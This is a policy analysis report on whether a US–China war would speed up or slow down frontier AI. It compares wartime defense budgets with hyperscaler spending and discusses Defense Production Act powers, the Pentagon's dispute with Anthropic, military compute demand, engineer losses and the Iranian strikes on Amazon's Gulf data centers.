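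Financial markets also recovered quickly. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), using data up to April 23, found that share prices were still high compared with earnings. Orrick's *Fed releases its semiannual Financial Stability Report* (2026) reports that investors demanded more compensation for holding long-term Treasury bonds, and that trading became harder but soon returned to normal.

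This is useful evidence against the idea that any large war would frighten investors away from AI, but it is much weaker evidence about a war with China. Iran does not make AI chips or hold much American debt, and the United States had almost no trade with it to lose. Chip plants in Taiwan and South Korea kept working, so the hyperscalers could still buy computing capacity. The figures also cannot show how much the hyperscalers would have planned to spend without the war.

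In October, Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-center capacity, even though it had the money and its customers wanted more. Losing Taiwan's chip factories would force much larger cuts of the same kind on every hyperscaler, whatever happened to their share prices.

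## Wartime defense budgets compared with private AI spending

The main argument that war would accelerate AI is that a government at war can spend more than any company. The four hyperscalers plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, most of it on AI data centers. The US government could match that in wartime, but only by raising the defense budget far above its current level or giving AI a much larger share of it.

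### The 2027 budget request and AI's share

President Trump asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for defense in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. According to the White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline Fact Sheet* (2026), this is 42 percent more than in fiscal 2026. The Pentagon would receive $1.45 trillion of it. About $1.1 trillion of that would come through the usual annual bills, and the other $350 billion depends on a separate reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority.

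The $1.5 trillion figure is a peacetime plan. Trump announced it in January, before the war with Iran, and the White House asked for money for that war separately in June, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Congress had not passed the $350 billion package by mid-November. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, reported that some lawmakers were worried about the cost and that the full $1.5 trillion looked unlikely to pass. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and the White House has been adjusting its approach since the midterm elections, according to Aviation Week's *Trump Administration Shifts Defense Budget Tactic Given Midterm Votes* (2026). The Senate's bill provides nearly $1.1 trillion, including $69 billion for items that Trump had put in the $350 billion package, such as missile defense and fighter aircraft (Senate Appropriations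 Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*).

Most of the new money for AI is in the $350 billion package, the part of the request least likely to pass. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the package's $102.5 billion for AI and autonomy as follows.

| Purpose | Request, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Buying drones and building up their manufacturers | 16.9 |
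| Defenses against drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying drone forces in the field | 13.5 |
| Software that lets drones work together | 4.5 |
| Drone operators, exercises and support | 4.3 |
| AI computing, largely government-owned | 46.0 |
| Classified "AI-enabled deterrence" | 2.4 |
| Other AI projects | 0.5 |

More than half is for drones and defenses against them, which would do little to improve general-purpose models. At most $48.9 billion, a little over 3 percent of the $1.5 trillion, could go to general AI and computing. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, gives a broader total of $58.5 billion, or just under 4 percent, which includes command and control systems.

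The $46 billion for computing would also cover several years. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports a plan to spend $29.5 billion in fiscal 2027 on secure data centers, AI chips and supercomputers, which may be the first part of the same program. The hyperscalers spend $46 billion about every three weeks. A commercial AI campus costs about $41 billion per gigawatt, so at that rate $46 billion would buy just over one gigawatt of capacity. The Pentagon would probably get less, because it wants hardened buildings approved for secret work. Some of its computers would go to military commands or into containers for use in the field, so only part of the capacity would train models.

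Congress has been cautious about spending so much so quickly. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, a small office that tests drones and had $225.9 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The Senate bill adds $3 billion for the group.

### How large a budget would have to be

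Matching private AI spending would take a fraction a/s of the defense budget, where a is private AI spending as a share of GDP and s is the defense budget as a share of GDP. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the $1,072.7 billion bill at 3.22 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $33.3 trillion. $730 billion is 2.2 percent of that GDP.

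The table applies this to the 2027 proposals and to the peak years of three past wars, using approximate historical shares of GDP.

| Defense budget | Share of GDP | Size in today's economy | Fraction needed to match $730 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill for 2027 | 3.2% | $1.07 trillion | 68% |
| Trump's request for 2027 | 4.5% | $1.5 trillion | 49% |
| Vietnam War peak, 1968 | 9% | $3.0 trillion | 24% |
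| Korean War peak, 1953 | 14% | $4.7 trillion | 16% |
| Second World War peak, 1944 | 37% | $12.3 trillion | 6% |

Matching private AI spending would take half of the 2027 US defense request, which no government would spend on AI. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) includes $756.8 billion for military research and for equipment such as new ships, aircraft and missiles, and nearly all of that would have to go to AI instead.

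With a defense budget on the scale of the Korean War, military spending on AI could conceivably match that of the hyperscalers. If AI kept the 3.3 percent share it has in the 2027 request, it would receive about $150 billion a year, a fifth of what the hyperscalers spend. Matching them would take a deliberate decision to make AI one of the main purposes of the war effort. With a budget on the scale of the Second World War, the same share would provide about $400 billion, and doubling it would be enough to match the hyperscalers.

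A wartime recession would not change these results much. If GDP fell by 6.6 percent, as Bloomberg Economics estimates for the first year of a war over Taiwan, a defense budget of 14 percent of GDP would be about $4.4 trillion, and matching private AI spending would take 17 percent of it. The level of private spending matters more. If a crash halved it, the government could fill the gap with 8 percent of a Korean-scale budget. If private spending instead passed $1 trillion a year, as Epoch AI expects, matching it would take more than 20 percent of that budget.

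Defense budgets also take time to grow. Defense spending was about 5 percent of GDP in fiscal 1950, which ended days after the Korean War began, and it did not peak until fiscal 1953. A war with China that lasted a few months would probably end before spending came near the Korean War peak. Congress can also be slow to approve war funding. Five months after the White House requested money for the Iran war, the parties were still heading for a clash over it. Congress would presumably act faster in a war with China, which would be a much greater emergency.

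### Munitions, ships, fuel and pay

Early in a war, the most urgent spending replaces what the fighting uses up. The Senate committee says that American operations in 2026 exposed how thin munitions stocks were, and those operations were far smaller than a war with China would be. The $350 billion package includes $47 billion for munitions, slightly more than for AI computing. About $4.8 billion of that would buy 373 THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles, at nearly $13 million each. Some would replace interceptors fired in the past year.

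Other large costs are hard to cut in wartime. The Senate bill includes $202.9 billion for pay and benefits, more than four times the whole request for AI computing, and a larger force would cost more. It also includes $42 billion for shipbuilding, which does not account for ships lost in a war, and $1.7 billion toward an expected shortfall in the fuel budget.

AI would therefore compete for funding with supplies that commanders needed within weeks. It would get the most money if leaders believed that better models could be ready in time to decide the war. If they expected a short war, they would have little reason to pay for a training run that would finish after it ended.

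### Guarantees and a national AI program

The case for acceleration is stronger if the government does not try to replace private investment dollar for dollar. When it guarantees a loan, it pays only if the borrower defaults, so a small budget can support much more lending. The $350 billion package includes $20 billion to back up to $200 billion of loans from the Office of Strategic Capital, the Pentagon's investment arm. This implies an expected cost of about 10 percent of the amount lent.

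At that rate, $73 billion, less than 5 percent of a $1.5 trillion budget, could support $730 billion of loans. If war made lending three times as risky, supporting the same loans would cost about $220 billion, or 15 percent of the budget. The existing loan program is for defense industry and supply chains in general, and loans cannot replace the money that labs raise by selling shares. But Washington could probably revive much of the lending for data centers after a crash without a defense budget on the scale of the Korean War.

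Public money could also help rebuild the chip supply, because a government can promise to buy a new plant's output when too few private customers will. The package has $23.6 billion for loans, purchase commitments and similar support for American production of military essentials, including the advanced packaging that AI chips need. This support could be much larger in a wartime budget. The $265 billion that TSMC has committed to Arizona would be about 6 percent of one year's defense budget on the scale of the Korean War.

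A more ambitious possibility is a single national AI program. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimates how large a training run such a program could carry out. It assumes the government would pool private companies' chips and spend a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project at its peak (0.4 percent, or $122 billion a year) or the Apollo program at its peak (0.8 percent, or $244 billion).

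They measured the run in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that a computer performs. Three years of spending at the Apollo level, followed by a 100-day run, gives

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The 0.8 is the share of the money that goes to hardware, and 1.3 is the yearly improvement in computing power per dollar. The 0.4 is the fraction of the chips' full speed that a real run achieves, and the 2 comes from using less precise but faster arithmetic. A second method, based on Nvidia's expected sales, gave the program 27 million H100 equivalents and a run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho settled on about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Epoch AI's earlier study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that runs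 of that size would probably be possible by 2030 without a national program.

Berg and Ho expected private American buyers to spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware anyway, close to the Apollo-level figure, so the program would accelerate development mainly by putting most of those chips into one training run. They estimated that pooling the chips would by itself bring larger runs forward by about a year. Private spending has since grown, and the hyperscalers now spend nearly three times Apollo's peak share of GDP. A program on Apollo's scale would therefore add to AI spending only if most private investment continued or had already collapsed.

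Berg and Ho acknowledge that a war over Taiwan could stop Nvidia from supplying the chips. One run of this size might still be possible if the war began now. The United States has the equivalent of about 22 to 29 million H100s, assuming that the number of chips running at the end of 2025 grew 2.5-fold during 2026 and that 72 percent of them are in the country. That is close to the 27 million Berg and Ho estimate the run would need, but the government would have to take nearly every AI chip in the country for 100 days. The chips are also spread over many sites, while Berg and Ho based their power estimate on a single site needing 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They thought priority access to new gas plants could provide that power.

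A huge training run could produce a much better model, but it would be hard to follow with a larger one without new chips. It would also be risky. Developers usually do a series of smaller test runs first, and Berg and Ho warn that more money cannot easily shorten the time these take.

### Does defense research bring in private research?

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) found that companies usually spend more of their own money on research when government research funding rises. If they spent less instead, public research money could leave AI no better off. Across industries in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, and across French companies, a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led, on average, to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research.

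Governments may fund industries that companies already find promising, so private research could rise alongside public funding without being caused by it. To reduce this problem, Moretti and colleagues used changes in defense research spending, which depend more on military and political events than on an industry's commercial prospects. This makes their result better evidence that public money causes private research to rise. Defense contracts might do this by paying for laboratories and knowledge that a company can also use in its commercial work.

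The percentage cannot be applied directly to AI, because private spending on AI is so much larger than public spending. Suppose the government spent $10 billion on AI research and companies spent $300 billion. Under the estimate, another $1 billion of public money, a 10 percent increase, would bring in $15 billion to $18 billion from companies, which is hard to believe. The estimate also describes ordinary changes in research budgets, not mobilization for a major war.

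Companies can do more research only if they can hire more people and buy more equipment. With few new chips on sale, a defense contract would more likely shift researchers and computing time between projects than add to the total. Moretti and colleagues' finding therefore better supports a long-term boost, once supplies had recovered, than acceleration during the war.

### When there are no chips to buy

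In 2026, spending on memory chips rose far faster than production, and nearly all the extra money went into higher prices. A wartime shortage of AI chips would be much worse. If deliveries fell to 15 percent of their prewar level and buyers kept spending the same amount, the average price would be nearly seven times as high. If public money then doubled total spending, the price would double again and the number of chips would stay the same. In practice the government would probably ration chips or control prices, but that too would only change who got the chips.

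Money could still keep loss-making labs open, pay researchers to look for more efficient methods, and buy AI developers some of the capacity that chipmakers now use for phones. This spending would reduce the slowdown, but in the first year or two it could not make up for the loss of most new chips.

Public money could do much more once new chip plants opened, if the government was still spending heavily by then. After the Second World War, US defense spending fell from more than a third of GDP to under 4 percent within three years, but after the Korean War it stayed near 9 percent or higher through 1960 because the Cold War continued. If a war with China ended in a similar standoff, large military budgets could last long enough to pay for the new plants' chips.

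## Wartime diversion of compute and engineers to military uses

Even if a government could not buy many new AI chips during a war, it could decide who used the existing ones and move engineers from research to military work. The effect on frontier AI would depend on how many chips and engineers the armed forces took, and on whether they wanted stronger models or just more use of current ones.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

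The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders first and allocate scarce goods for national defense. Its most common tool is the priority-rated order. An agency attaches a rating to a contract, and the supplier must fill it ahead of unrated orders and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. A rated order for a cloud company's computing time would put the Pentagon ahead of the AI labs that rent chips there. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls this power well established and notes that agencies already use it to buy software and IT services.

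The Act also lets the president require companies to accept contracts, and to allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever terms national defense requires. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the military cannot get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. AI chips would easily meet both conditions after the loss of Taiwan's plants. Courts have rarely had to define the limits of the allocation power, because presidents have barely used it since the 1950s.

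Congress let the government's power to take property under the Act expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Amazon and Microsoft would therefore still own their data centers, but the government could decide much of what ran in them.

A third tool is the voluntary agreement. Competitors that pool their resources normally risk antitrust suits, but the Act gives them a legal defense if they do so under a government-approved agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set one up for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. AI labs could use one to combine their chips for a single training run. But no company has to join, and a lab would be reluctant to show rivals its best methods.

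Most powers under the Defense Production Act expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews them. A stopgap funding bill moved the date from September 30 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026) and became law on September 2 (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026). When the Act lapsed in October and November 2025, agencies could not issue new rated contracts, although they could arguably still place rated orders under existing ones (Haynes Boone, *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*). The section on voluntary agreements is among the few that never expire (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025).

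A lapse would probably not matter for long in a war with China, since Congress could renew the Act within days. A pending House bill would extend the Act to 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. Its limits would restrain a president in peacetime but have little effect in a major war, when the president could declare an emergency.

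### Could the government order a lab to train a model?

The Defense Production Act applies more clearly to compute than to model training. Cloud companies already sell computing time, so a priority order would only require them to provide an existing service sooner. A lab ordered to train a new model could argue that this is not a product it makes. The Commerce Department's rules partly support that argument, because by default a company may reject a priority order for something it does not supply.

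Rozenshtein applies this distinction to two demands. The first is for an existing model without the contract terms that restrict its use. The government can argue that the product is the same and only the conditions differ, while the lab can reply that the restrictions are part of what it sells. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation slightly favors the government here. The second demand, that a lab retrain a model without its safety restrictions, would be harder to defend because the result looks much more like a new product. The government could still cite the Act's definition of services, which includes developing critical technology.

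Forced retraining would also raise a free speech question, since a court might treat decisions about how a model behaves as expression. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused, ruling that Congress had chosen not to grant such a power. But the FBI was relying on a much vaguer law, so the Pentagon would have a stronger case.

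The government might not need to win this argument, because it could send its orders to the companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab that refused to cooperate could lose its chips to one that agreed. Refusing an order is also a crime under the Act, so a lab would more likely comply under protest and ask a court to intervene.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government came close to testing these questions in February 2026. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

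The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from defense work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) described the second threat as forcing the company to tailor its model to military needs, which could have meant retraining it.

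Anthropic refused, and the government chose the designation. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with the company. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential.

The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon made two designations under two laws. On August 27, the California court ruled for Anthropic on the first because the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. On September 25, the appeals court in Washington upheld the second, 2–1. The majority accepted that built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation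 of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge wrote that openly enforcing contract terms is not the kind of risk the law covers.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

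### Leverage in peacetime and in war

The dispute suggests that in peacetime the government can punish a leading lab more easily than it can compel one. The Pentagon contract was worth at most about $100 million a year, around 1 percent of Anthropic's $9 billion annualized revenue at the start of 2026. The ban on contractors threatened far more, but Anthropic still kept both limits. It gave the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

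Anthropic also had some leverage. Wildeford pointed out in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* that in February Claude was the only frontier model known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks. A replacement could take time to approve, since Anthropic's clearance for classified projects had taken 18 months. The government required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while it was being replaced. Pentagon officials also kept negotiating a contract after the ban, and by August the government was discussing work with Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

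That leverage would shrink as other labs moved onto classified networks. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work. Some employees of rival labs supported Anthropic, including a group from OpenAI and Google that filed a court brief on its behalf. A lab would suffer if it lost researchers over a military contract, although an attack on American forces would probably change many of those researchers' minds.

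Courts would also be less likely to protect a lab in wartime. When the Washington court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed financial harm to one company against interference with military AI "during an active military conflict." That conflict was with Iran, and judges would presumably defer even more in a war with China. The restrictions would also be hard to defend outside court, because they exist only in the contract and Anthropic can neither enforce them technically nor see how the military uses Claude.

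### What armed forces would do with AI

Most immediate military uses need a good model that already works reliably. Intelligence staff want help translating intercepted messages, searching reports and comparing satellite images. Targeting staff want to combine those sources into lists of possible targets, and logistics staff want to plan shipments and repairs. A somewhat stronger model would make fewer mistakes at these jobs, but a commander might prefer an older one that the staff had tested for months. Drones mostly run small models on onboard chips, so they would take little capacity from data centers.

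The 2026 war with Iran offers some evidence. The Wall Street Journal reported at the start of the war that American commanders were using Claude to assess intelligence, help identify targets and simulate battles, even though Trump had just banned it. The Washington Post reported that Claude worked inside Maven, a system built by the software company Palantir that combines surveillance data and helps officers rank targets. Both newspapers relied largely on unnamed sources. Axios had earlier reported that the military used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

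These reports are good evidence that armed forces now use general-purpose language models in combat, but it is hard to tell from them how much the models help, because nobody has published a comparison with the same work done without them. The reports also describe new uses of existing models, and none mentions the military asking for a larger model to fight Iran.

### How much compute would this take?

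Military use of current models would probably take only a small share of American AI chips. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes about two arithmetic operations for every parameter the model uses. The number of chips needed is therefore about

2 × N × T / (86,400 × F × u)

where N is the number of parameters in use, T the number of tokens per day, F the chip's top speed in operations per second, and u the fraction of that speed it achieves on average. There are 86,400 seconds in a day.

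Suppose 200,000 military staff each have AI agents that process 20 million tokens a day, far more than a person could read. Assume the model uses 200 billion parameters for each token, and that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations per second at best and averages 20 percent of that. The work would take about 93,000 H100s. Adding one H100 for each of 10,000 video feeds brings the total to about 103,000, and tripling that to cover busy periods and backup sites raises it to about 310,000.

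The military would take 1.1 to 1.4 percent of the American stock of roughly 22 to 29 million H100 equivalents. Losing that share would set compute back by less than a week of growth at the peacetime rate of 2.5-fold a year. All of the inputs to this estimate are guesses. If the estimate were too low by a factor of ten, the military would take 11 to 14 percent of the stock, and the setback would be about two months of growth at most.

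Targeting alone would need very little compute. If a model processed 10 million tokens per target and the military struck 1,000 targets a day, about 230 H100s could run it.

The supply of secure data centers would limit the military's classified computing more than the supply of chips. Classified work needs approved buildings, networks and staff, and most commercial data centers have none of these. In the first months of a war, the military might therefore be unable to use even 1 percent of the country's chips for classified work. It could relax its security rules, but that would make spying and sabotage easier.

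The burden could also fall unevenly. Taking 310,000 H100s from the five leading labs would have removed 5 percent of their combined total at the end of 2025, but a single lab supplying all of them would have lost a much larger share of its own chips. Unless the government ordered otherwise, a lab would probably supply the military from the chips that serve its customers rather than from those it uses for research.

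### Why cyber operations could be different

Cyber operations may be the military use that gains most from frontier capability. An attacker needs a flaw that the defender has not fixed, and a slightly better model may find flaws that weaker models missed. Once the other country has an equally good model, it can find and repair the same flaws, and much of the advantage disappears. A model used to summarize reports does not lose its value this way when the enemy gets a better one.

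Offensive cyber operations also suit reinforcement learning, because an attack on a test system either succeeds or fails, which gives a clear training signal. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed such operations before the dispute, so the two limits the company kept would not have prevented this use.

Running the agents could take more compute than all the other uses together. On the same assumptions about the model and chips, an agent that processes 500 tokens per second keeps one H100 busy, so a million agents searching for flaws around the clock would take a million H100s, or 3 to 5 percent of the American stock. The United States could still spare that many, and the national training run that Berg and Ho describe would need far more.

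Cyber operations may not drive a race to larger models. Many attacks rely on stolen passwords or on access that spies gained years earlier, which a better model cannot quickly supply. A country might also get more from running an existing model a thousand times than from waiting for the next one. A government that fears attack may want its best engineers repairing software instead of training models. This argument is plausible but untested in a war between two countries with frontier models.

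### Engineers in Israel, Ukraine and Russia

The table gives approximate figures, from government agencies and industry groups, on what happened to technology industries that lost workers to the army or to emigration in recent wars.

| | Workers called up or lost | What happened to output |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, from October 2023 | About 15 percent called up at first; about 2 percent left the country by July 2024 | High-tech exports roughly steady at $73 billion in 2023 |
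| Ukraine, from February 2022 | A few percent in the armed forces in 2022; about a fifth abroad | IT exports rose from $6.9 billion in 2021 to $7.3 billion in 2022, then fell to $6.45 billion in 2024 |
| Russia, from February 2022 | About 10 percent left in 2022 | Domestic software sales grew as Western companies left |

Israel had the largest sudden loss of workers to the army. It called up more than 300,000 reservists, and about 70 percent of technology companies in an early survey reported disruption. The economy shrank by more than 5 percent in the last quarter of 2023. Technology did better than most industries because much of the work could continue remotely and many reservists returned within months. Investment in Israeli technology companies rose by roughly 30 percent in 2024. The harm appeared more slowly, through emigration and a small fall in technology employment.

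Ukraine lost fewer technology workers to the army than to other countries, and many who moved abroad kept working for the same employers. The government also let companies it considered critical keep many workers out of the draft. By 2024 IT exports were only 7 percent below their prewar level. But they had grown by more than a third in 2021, so the loss was much larger compared with what they would have been in peacetime. With even 20 percent annual growth after 2021, they would have reached $12 billion in 2024, nearly twice the actual figure. A worldwide slump in outsourcing explains part of the gap.

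Russia exempted many IT workers from its mobilization in September 2022, but the war still drove IT workers out of the country. Its digital minister said that about 100,000 had left that year and not returned, and that 80 percent of them still worked for Russian companies. Johannes Wachs tracked active programmers on GitHub and found that by November 2022, 11.1 percent of those in Russia had listed a new country, compared with 2.8 percent in similar countries nearby. Those who left were also more active and better connected than those who stayed, so the number who left understates the loss.

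The three cases suggest that a technology industry can survive losing a tenth of its workers, but they don't show how much frontier research would suffer. None of these countries was building the world's best AI models, and exports measure current business better than long-term research, because a company can keep serving customers for a year after it stops developing anything new.

American labs would probably lose a smaller share of their engineers to the armed forces. The United States has not drafted anyone since 1973, and a government that wanted better AI would have good reason to exempt the people who build it. Losses of staff born in China are a separate problem and could be larger. Labs are more likely to reassign engineers to military projects than to lose them to the armed forces. If a lab with 2,000 technical staff assigned 200 to adapt its models for classified networks, it would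 divert 10 percent of them from research.

With chips scarce, losing 10 percent of researchers might reduce progress by less than 10 percent, because each remaining researcher would have more compute for experiments. Losing the few people who know how to run the largest training jobs to the military would slow progress more.

### Would military demand starve research or drive it?

The main argument that diversion would slow research is that it would take engineers and management attention away from it. Wartime customers want working tools within weeks, and the engineers best able to provide them are often the ones building the next model. Security rules would slow both the military work and model development. Priority orders could also break up the large clusters that labs need for training, which would do more damage than one would expect from the number of chips taken.

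Military use could instead accelerate frontier development by showing leaders what AI can do and making them want better models. If the US government saw a rival gain from a stronger model, most plausibly in cyber operations, it could use the Defense Production Act to give one lab its competitors' compute. The same legal powers could therefore slow or accelerate development of the best model, depending on who received the chips.

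The compute estimates slightly support the second view, because ordinary military use is too small to deprive research of much compute by itself. Labs would lose far more compute to the halt in chip deliveries than to the Pentagon. In a war of a few months, diversion would probably cause a small slowdown, mostly by distracting engineers. In a war lasting years, leaders would have time to benefit from a new model, and military demand would more likely become another reason to build one.

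## Whether the leading labs and their data centers would survive

Installed chips are useful in a war only if their data centers keep running and the labs that use them stay open. Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in 2026 are the only real-world test so far of what happens when a government uses force against commercial cloud computing.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. Amazon said the strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and that water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage at some sites (Chan 2026, *Iran's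 revenge*).

Amazon designs its cloud to survive the loss of a building. Each region has at least three separate zones, up to 100 kilometers apart, that can take over from one another. But the drones knocked out two of the three UAE zones at once, so standard backup plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Banks, payment services and other businesses in the region lost service.

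The outages lasted far longer than Amazon's first updates implied. At the end of April, 37 of its UAE services were still disrupted, and the company expected repairs to take several months (Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026)). Cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. On September 15, Amazon said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE (Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026)). It plans to replace the lost equipment but has given no date.

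Most customers had already recovered by then. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that they restored their systems in other regions from backups or from data they could still copy. A frontier lab could protect its models the same way, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up only about two terabytes. But the lab would also need somewhere to train the next model, and no region has hundreds of thousands of idle AI chips. A lab that lost a data center would therefore lose computing power, but its models and code would probably survive.

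Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon's data centers because the company supported the American military. They also told state media that they wanted to learn the data centers' role in enemy operations. RUSI's analysts think Iran very probably did not know whether the data centers did any military work. They suggest that Iran also wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, hurt companies that the American stock market depends on, and disrupt daily life.

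Iran then widened its threats. The news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. On March 31 the Guards named 18 companies and accused American technology and AI firms of helping to plan assassinations (bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026)). In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI complex under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners.

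### Changes to Gulf building plans

So far the attacks seem to have changed how the Gulf builds AI data centers more than whether it builds them. Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt campus. People familiar with the project told Reuters that this first part would go ahead with added protection, but that the UAE would probably spread the rest across the country, put some of it underground and add air defenses (The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026)). G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned.

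OpenAI's commitment is less clear. It was expected to take a fifth of the campus, but by September it had not signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tom's Hardware cites. In November it signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, and it already runs models for the emirate's government on chips inside the UAE (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Serving a government takes far fewer chips than frontier training, so the agreements are weak evidence that OpenAI will train its largest models there.

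*The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argues that Iran's strikes failed because the Gulf still has patient state investors, cheap energy and a good location for serving South Asia and East Africa. Soliman also thinks the region can defend its data centers. By May 6 Iran had launched 5,208 drones and 2,201 ballistic missiles, and about 95 percent of the drones and 93 percent of the missiles had hit nothing.

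Those rates are less reassuring for a single large site. If each drone has a 5 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 does so is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

One drone would not destroy a gigawatt campus, but the Amazon strikes show that a few hits can close a data center for months.

### How concentrated American AI sites are

The United States has far more capacity to lose and is much farther from the likely fighting. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers, most of them American, with the biggest clusters in Texas, Ohio and Virginia. The five largest data centers are in different states and together have the equivalent of about 4.9 million H100s, or 17 to 22 percent of the American total of 22 to 29 million. The largest has 5 to 7 percent.

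At the peacetime growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, losing the largest site would set the United States back three to four weeks, and losing all five about two and a half to three months. An attacker would have to destroy 60 percent of American AI compute to do as much damage as a year without growth. A halt in chip deliveries is therefore a much greater threat to the country's total compute than any plausible attack on a few sites.

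A single lab could lose much more. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Assuming that grew fourfold in 2026, its largest site, in Texas, holds around 15 percent of its compute. The site's share of training compute could be higher because training needs many chips in one place, although Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) cautions that operators can divide a site among many jobs and users.

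AI computing power is also becoming more concentrated. The computing power of the world's largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is faster than total AI computing power is growing.

### Missile strikes on the American mainland

American intelligence agencies believe China can already hit the United States with conventional weapons (BusinessWorld's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*). Their 2026 assessment lists China among the countries developing advanced missiles that can reach the American homeland, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Flags Expanding Missile, Cyber Threats to US* (2026). Data centers have little protection against such weapons, because their fences and guards are meant to stop intruders.

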